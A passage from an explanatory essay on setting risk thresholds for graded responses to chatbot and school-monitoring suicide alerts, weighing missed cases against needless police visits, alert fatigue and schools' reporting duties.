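This graded response gives some help to 64 of the 73 people who need it and sends police needlessly to 25 others. If the service sent police whenever the risk was above 1%, it would reach the same 64 people but make 936 needless visits. If it did nothing until the risk reached 33%, 48 of the 73 would get no help. An evaluator can therefore believe that misses are much worse than false alarms and still oppose sending police on weak evidence.

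Each threshold also needs its own definition of risk. Among the people whom clinicians assessed after a mental-health chatbot's alerts, 58% reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but only about 1% reported suicidal thoughts at that moment. The average alert was therefore well above the 33% threshold for a police visit under the first definition but far below it under the second. The police threshold should apply to immediate danger and reflect only the benefit a visit adds beyond gentler steps. If a counsellor can reach the person within minutes, a police visit adds little and needs stronger evidence.

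Gaggle already grades its alerts. It merely logs minor violations such as swearing, sends schools a non-urgent notice about material such as references to suicide without an imminent threat, and phones them about emergencies. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that takes an even gentler first step when its classifier detects a possible risk, asking the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a hotline number and helps write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

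The question takes a few seconds to answer and improves the estimate of risk before anyone calls a parent. However, a pupil who fears that call can say no, and a day may be too long to wait for the clinician.

### Where graded responses fail

Unneeded banners do little harm only if people keep reading banners. At a 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 people who barely qualify for the banner don't need it, and those who see it often may learn to ignore it. If that halved the benefit of each banner, the ratio of benefit to harm would fall from 100:1 to 50:1, and the threshold would rise to about 2%. How quickly people learn to ignore crisis banners is unknown. But none of the adults whom Zuromski and colleagues interviewed reported using a crisis line that a chatbot had suggested, so even the first banner may do less good than the 100:1 ratio assumes.

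A gentle step may also be too weak. In the example, 24 people who needed help got only a banner. A service that counts everyone who received any response as caught would report a sensitivity of 88% (64 of 73), although some of those 24 may have needed someone to come to them immediately. The pupil in Gaggle's letter was about to take the pills when her mother arrived, and a hotline number might not have stopped her. Evaluators should count a response that was too weak as a miss, just as a triage test does when a chatbot tells someone with an emergency to see a doctor in two days.

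Graded responses also depend on what the people who receive the alerts are allowed to do. A Tennessee school that must report every threat of mass violence can't just talk to a student who was probably joking, even if the vendor marks the alert as non-urgent. The vendor would have to set the school's threshold for that alert as if the alert went straight to the police.
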